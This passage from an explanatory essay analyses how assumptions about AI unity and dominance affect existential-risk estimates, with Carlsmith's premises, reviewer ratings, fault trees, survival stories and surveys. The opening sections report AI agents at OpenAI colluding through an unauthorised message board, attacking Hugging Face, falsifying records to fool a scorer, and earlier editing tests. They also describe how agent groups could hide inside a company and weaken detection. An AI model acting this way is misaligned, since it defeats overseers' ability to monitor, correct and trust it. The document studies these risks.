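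This team was more than eight times as large as the group on the message board, so it is better evidence of how much work many agents can do together. It is much weaker evidence that agents will cooperate on their own, because OpenAI started these agents specifically to work on the problem. A computer could also check the finished proof, so mathematicians didn't need to trust the agents that wrote it. Nobody could have checked the message board group's work like this, because OpenAI's leaders didn't know the group existed.

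The two cases may still be connected. If OpenAI is right that unauthorised cooperation grew out of training for authorised cooperation, training models to work in very large teams may also make them more likely to form teams that nobody asked for. Developers could try to teach agents to cooperate only through approved channels. OpenAI says it is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

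### How close it came to a takeover

In an essay quoted in Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, Cotra wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She compared it with the cheating that researchers had documented six months earlier, when a single agent might edit the tests it was supposed to pass. She thought that after another jump of the same size in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness, agents might try hard to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, and she expected them to be capable of this within about six months. Such a group could then recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect it, while the company handed over more and more of its work.

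Cotra's 50% describes how far AIs have come along one possible route to a takeover, not how likely a takeover is. If four steps remained, each with a 50% chance of following from the one before, the chance of a takeover would be about 6%. The remaining steps may also be harder than the earlier ones. The July agents ran on OpenAI's computers and stopped when their runs ended, and in January Cotra thought AIs might need five to ten years before they could survive without people.

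The agents' aims are another reason for caution. They were trying to pass a test, and nearly all the deception in the records targeted the automated scorer or security software. Investigators found only rare and weak signs that agents were trying to hide from people. But agents trying to fool a scorer developed ways to falsify the records that humans would later read. A group with a different aim could use the same methods against human investigators.

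OpenAI attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. It reports that agents running with the instructions and software of its public products are over 100 times less likely to attack outside systems during this test. This is a good reason not to assume that the agents customers use would behave the same way as those in the incident. It is less reassuring about the models that companies test privately, which may be more capable and have fewer safeguards.

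The word "rare" is also hard to reconcile with the earlier boards. Agents built one in May. In July they used a different method to build another, about five hours before the one that became popular. The experimental model may have learned the habit during training, so these are not independent cases. Even so, they suggest that similar conditions would produce a similar group again.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, is closer to Cotra's view. He saw "a culture of emergent cooperation among AI systems" and worries that AIs coordinate better and faster than people do. Patel accepts that the public evidence doesn't rule out something worse, such as agents still running secretly inside OpenAI. But Platformer quotes him as doubting that this happened, because he would expect the consequences to be obvious by now. That argument doesn't rule out agents patient enough to do nothing visible.

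The incident also tests the assumption that humans act as one. An OpenAI team noticed messages between agents in late May, but the leaders who handled a security problem in early July did not understand the messages' importance. OpenAI says that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But an alert helps only if people act on it. On June 27, a security tool detected unusual activity, and OpenAI's staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

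## How the assumptions change expert probability estimates

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 by assigning probabilities to six premises. The AIs in his argument make plans, understand how gaining power over people would help those plans, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. He estimated each probability assuming that all the earlier premises are true, so multiplying the six gives the chance that all the premises are true.

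| Premise | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Building such AIs becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
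| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

An existential catastrophe here is an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity, so it need not kill anyone. Carlsmith called his total estimate of about 5% unstable. It ranged from about 1% to 40% when he replaced his best guesses with low or high ones. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%, but the note announcing the change gives only the new total.

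By late 2026 the first two premises look nearly certain, since companies are competing to build agents that plan for days and solve problems that mathematicians could not. Setting both to 100% and keeping the other four unchanged gives an overall estimate of 9.9%.

### Power-seeking in aggregate

None of Carlsmith's premises requires one AI to dominate the rest. He asks whether the combined power-seeking of all misaligned AIs disempowers humanity, and he treats many competing AIs the same as one. He compares this to the position of chimpanzees today, who have no say in how humans run the world even though no single person or institution rules it. He also doesn't assume that AI improves suddenly or that one developer gets far ahead.

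Coordination between AIs matters mainly to the premise about disempowerment. Carlsmith mentions cooperation between copies of an AI and between AIs with different goals, but he doesn't assign it a separate probability, so readers have to estimate for themselves how much of his 40% for this premise depends on it.

Suppose there is a 40% chance that the misaligned AIs act as one, and that they have a 70% chance of disempowering humanity if they do and a 20% chance if they don't. The premise then has a probability of 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 20% = 40%, the same as Carlsmith's estimate. A reader who thinks unity is 80% likely gets 60% for this premise and 7.7% for the whole argument, while one who thinks it is 10% likely gets 25% and 3.2%. In this example, the disagreement about unity changes the total by a factor of only 2.4. It would matter more if divided AIs almost never succeeded, and not at all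 if humans were just as likely to lose control through a slow decline that needs no cooperation among the AIs.

The premise about the difficulty of alignment also affects how similar the AIs are expected to be. If aligned AIs are much harder to build than misaligned ones, the same flaw in training methods probably affects several companies' AIs at once. Many AIs could then be misaligned even if they never cooperated.

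### How reviewers rated the premises

Open Philanthropy, the foundation that employed Carlsmith, collected reviews of the argument from a dozen people. It also paid Good Judgment, a forecasting company, to have the premises rated by superforecasters, people with unusually accurate forecasting records. Carlsmith published their May 2023 ratings in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The table compares them with his own and those of three reviewers: Aschenbrenner, Kokotajlo and the philosopher David Thorstad.

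| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Aschenbrenner | Kokotajlo | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AIs possible and affordable** | 65% | 80% | 25% | 77% | 75% |
| **Strong incentives** | 80% | 90% | 80% | 90% | 20% |
| **Alignment much harder** | 40% | 58% | 40% | 75% | 0.1% |
| **Over $1 trillion of damage** | 65% | 25% | 65% | 90% | 30% |
| **Humanity disempowered** | 40% | 5% | 20% | 95% | 0.5% |
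| **Existential catastrophe** | 95% | 40% | 50% | 98% | 98% |
| **Overall estimate** | 5% | 1% | 0.5% | 65% | 0.00002% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises and much more optimistic about the rest. They differed from him most on disempowerment, by a factor of eight. Replacing only his estimate for that premise with their 5% lowers his total to 0.6%, while replacing it with Kokotajlo's 95% raises the total to 12%.

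Some of the reviewers' reasons concern power and unity. Aschenbrenner thought people could correct misbehaving AIs fairly easily, partly because many actors would hold power and other AIs would help. He made exceptions for a sudden intelligence explosion and for AIs that all deceive people over a long period. His low estimate therefore depends on rejecting something close to the assumptions that one system will dominate and that many systems will act as one. Lifland, who estimated 30%, thought the argument gave too little weight to the problems that many actors create.

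In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares agreed that the risk is at least 5% but considered that number "much too low". His own estimate was above 77%. He and Carlsmith may differ partly because they disagree about how easily an AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage.

People's overall estimates don't always match the probabilities they give the premises. Kokotajlo's six probabilities multiply to 44%, and the superforecasters' multiply to 0.2%. The superforecasters' figures are medians, and the product of medians need not equal the median of the individual products. People may also rate later premises too low because they struggle to imagine that the earlier ones have come true. The estimate for disempowerment, for example, is conditional on AIs having already done a trillion dollars of damage, in which case many safeguards must have failed. Carlsmith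 also pointed out that a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true, so the product is a lower bound on its probability.

The last premise is that if nearly all humans permanently lost power to AIs, this would be an existential catastrophe. The superforecasters thought this was more likely false than true. Aschenbrenner gave it an even chance because he expected the AIs' values to be only slightly wrong and possibly better than human ones. Carlsmith was less willing to defer to forecasters on this premise because it depends largely on ethics.

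All these ratings predate the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. The attack resembles what Carlsmith calls a warning shot, in which an AI seeks power while people can still stop it. He expected warning shots to prompt a response but doubted that the response would always be enough. Developers might correct the behaviour they can see without changing the goal behind it, and some might carry on despite the danger.

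### A fault tree with dominance built in

A fault tree is a diagram that engineers use to work out how something like a nuclear power station could fail. The accident is at the top, and the branches below it show the events that would cause it. An AND gate means that all the events below it must happen, while an OR gate means that any one of them is enough.

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew such a tree for AI. Their catastrophe happens only if a superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage over humanity and then acts unsafely. This requires six conditions:

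1. Superintelligence can arise from an AI that improves itself.
2. People build an AI that can start this process.
3. Containment fails.
4. Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail.
5. The AI does not make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters the AI from acting unsafely.

Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities, because they thought many of the inputs too uncertain.

Because the tree requires a decisive advantage, it can't show how much risk would remain without one. A war between evenly matched AIs would not count toward its risk estimate, however many people it killed. The tree allows for more than one superintelligence but has no branch for whether they cooperate.

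Barrett and Baum's model includes other AIs in two places. They can stop an AI from gaining a decisive advantage, which Barrett and Baum call AI enforcement, and they can interfere with another AI's goals and make them unsafe. If an AI has a 50% chance of escaping every other form of containment, and rival AIs would stop 60% of those escapes, containment fails 20% of the time overall. If the rivals are too weak to resist, or are strong but join the escaping AI, it fails 50% of the time. Assuming dominance therefore raises this part of the estimate by the same amount as assuming unity.

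Barrett and Baum also use a narrower idea of catastrophe than Carlsmith. In their fault tree, they assume that losing control to a superintelligence is not in itself a catastrophe. If an AI seized power against people's wishes but then treated them well, Carlsmith would probably consider the result a catastrophe, but it would not count as one in the fault tree.

### Counting the ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne start from the other end and ask how humanity could survive. They describe four "survival stories":

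- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AIs have goals that keep them from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** people reliably detect and disable the AIs that would destroy it.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail. If each has a 50% chance of succeeding once the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. It rises to 66% if each story's chance of succeeding is 10%, and falls to 0.01% if each story's chance is 90%. These figures are not directly comparable with Carlsmith's 5%, because they cover thousands of years and count near-extinction and a severe loss of personal autonomy as destruction.

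The four stories did not include rivalry between AIs. In a reply, the philosopher Dung pointed out that many misaligned AIs could stop one another from taking control, even if humans oversaw none of them. He compared this with humanity today, where no single person can destroy everyone and large groups that wanted to would struggle to coordinate.

Cappelen and colleagues were happy to add this as a fifth story. If it had a 20% chance of succeeding after the other four had failed, the risk in the example would fall from 6.25% to 5%, and with a 50% chance, to 3.1%. An analyst who assumes that one AI dominates, or that all of them act together, sets the fifth story's chance of success to zero.

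Cappelen and colleagues are unsure whether many AIs would be safer than one, because the AIs might fight or the aligned ones might be too weak to protect people. If the AIs bargained instead, humans might get a modest share of the world's resources, which cautious people would prefer to a small chance of getting everything.

Dung also argued that the survival method gives an upper bound on the risk because it may leave out ways to survive, whereas arguments like Carlsmith's give a lower bound because they may leave out routes to disaster. If one person's lower bound is higher than their upper bound, at least one of their estimates must be wrong. Cappelen and colleagues accept the point but doubt that they have missed enough ways to survive to make their figure much too high.

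The method could also underestimate the risk. Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, argued that a technical plateau might not keep humanity safe, because limited AIs could still cause what Kasirzadeh calls accumulative risk. In the example with four 50% chances, half of futures end in a technical plateau. If society still collapsed in 4% of those, the total risk would rise from 6.25% to 8.25%. She added that accidents may be less likely to prompt a ban on this kind of AI, because a weakening system can absorb small shocks until it reaches a tipping point.

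Cappelen and colleagues reply that AIs able to cause extinction over hundreds of years would count as powerful, so such a future would not be a technical plateau. This keeps the model consistent, but anyone estimating the chance of a plateau must exclude those futures, which is easy to forget. The model also leaves out some disasters caused by human division. Cappelen and colleagues give the example of a nuclear war between the United States and China that starts because of an AI race, before either country has built a powerful AI.

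Vredenburgh would also count a future in which people survive with very low wellbeing. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that competition for resources is likely to lead to this, because AIs that took enough to leave people at subsistence would probably keep taking more until nobody survived.

### Five systems with the same chance of misalignment

Suppose there are five AI systems, each with a 10% chance of being misaligned. If one of them dominates the others, only its goals matter, and the chance of catastrophe is 10%. If they are equally strong, the chance depends on how many misaligned systems it takes to cause a catastrophe and on how correlated their alignment is.

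In the table, the five systems have some chance of sharing a single outcome, either aligned or misaligned. Otherwise, each system's alignment is independent of the others'.

| Misaligned systems needed | Independent | 10% chance of a shared outcome | 50% chance | Always shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Any one** | 41% | 38% | 25% | 10% |
| **At least three** | 0.9% | 1.8% | 5.4% | 10% |
| **All five** | 0.001% | 1.0% | 5.0% | 10% |

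If five AI systems each have an independent 10% chance of being misaligned, the chance that at least one is misaligned is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, while the chance that all five are is 0.1⁵, or 0.001%. People who agree about the risk from each system can therefore disagree about the total risk by a factor of about 41,000, depending on whether they think a catastrophe requires one misaligned system or all five. If the systems are always either all aligned or all misaligned, the total risk is 10% however many misaligned systems a catastrophe requires, the same as with one dominant system.

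A weak correlation between the systems matters most when all of them have to take part. A 10% chance of a shared outcome raises the risk in that case about a thousandfold, from 0.001% to 1%, but slightly lowers it when any one system is enough. Five copies of one model would probably belong near the right-hand column. Models from different companies might fall in the middle, because developers train them on similar data with similar methods.

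The table's figures rest on the assumption that misaligned systems would be willing to work together whenever a catastrophe requires several of them. If their goals conflict, some may refuse, and the true figures in the lower rows would be smaller.

The number of AIs needed to cause harm may also depend on the harm. One reckless AI might be enough to start a deadly pandemic, while a lasting takeover might need all five. The same independent systems could then pose a 41% risk of mass death and almost no risk of takeover.

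Adding AIs raises the risk if any one of them can cause a catastrophe alone. If each of ten independent systems has a 10% chance of being misaligned, the chance that at least one is misaligned is 65%. But if a catastrophe requires more than half of the systems to be misaligned, the risk falls from 0.9% with five systems to about 0.015% with ten.

Aligned AIs may also try to stop misaligned ones. Suppose all the misaligned AIs act together and each aligned AI has an independent 30% chance of stopping them. Each system then has a 10% chance of being misaligned and a 63% chance (0.9 × 0.7) of being aligned but unable to stop the misaligned ones. With *n* systems, the risk is 0.73ⁿ − 0.63ⁿ, where the second term removes the cases in which no AI is misaligned.

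| Number of systems | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 3 | 14% |
| 5 | 11% |
| 10 | 3% |

Adding AI systems raises the risk at first, because any of them might be misaligned and there are few defenders. Adding more eventually lowers it, because a misaligned AI has to overcome more opponents. Encouraging more AI developers could therefore raise the risk at first, even if it would eventually lower it. If the extra systems are copies that are either all aligned or all misaligned, the risk stays at 10%, because there are no aligned AIs to resist if the copies are misaligned.

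### What surveys ask

Most surveys ask experts for a total probability and let them choose their own assumptions. According to *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a survey from 2012–2014 found that people in fields such as the philosophy of AI put the chance of an existential catastrophe at around 20%, while technical AI researchers put it at around 7%. In a large later survey by AI Impacts, the median machine learning researcher gave a 5–10% chance of extinction. Two researchers who both answer 10% may have different events in mind, such as a single AI overpowering everyone or many AIs failing at once.

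For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Clarke, Carlier and Schuett wrote to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance in August 2020, and 75 replied. They asked the researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide the probability between five scenarios and "other". One scenario was a single hostile AI that quickly becomes capable of dominating the world. Two came from Christiano's *What failure looks like*, and the other two were war and deliberate misuse.

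The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios and 20% for "other". (Medians need not add up to 100%.) Despite the similar medians, respondents disagreed strongly, and many thought some scenarios much more likely than others. The result does not support treating a single dominant AI as the standard case, at least among the researchers who replied in 2020.

A scenario's share of the total probability of an AI catastrophe doesn't show how much risk the scenario poses. Suppose two experts each give the single-AI scenario a 10% share. If one puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% and the other at 50%, their estimates for that scenario are 0.1% and 5%. The scenarios also differ in speed, in the AIs' goals and in the part humans play, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of unity.

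In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract experts' arguments about AI from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. Of 209 conclusions about existential risk, 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. Optimists and pessimists differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. They seldom disagreed about current facts, and differences in values played a smaller part than in the debate about AI companions.

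One of the optimists was the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who argued that breakthroughs would spread quickly through the industry, so nobody would keep a decisive advantage for long. He also expected people's own AI assistants to block other AIs' attempts to manipulate them, much as a spam filter blocks unwanted email. In the first argument, he rejects the assumption of dominance. The second also depends on the assistants staying loyal to their users, so it would fail if they colluded with the manipulative AIs. Koçak and colleagues compared him with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence and that humanity would get no second chance. They found that both men consider extinction unacceptable but disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from failures.

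The podcast's guests are not a representative sample of experts, and the study doesn't measure how likely they think a catastrophe is. None of the surveys described here isolates the effect of the unity assumption either. A survey could do so by asking each expert how likely powerful AIs are to cooperate closely against humans, how likely a catastrophe would be if they did, and how likely it would be if they didn't. Answers of 30%, 40% and 10% would imply a 19% chance of catastrophe, with 12 percentage points coming from cases where the AIs cooperate. Asking separately about takeover and the number of deaths would also show whether experts think unity makes a catastrophe more likely, more deadly or both.
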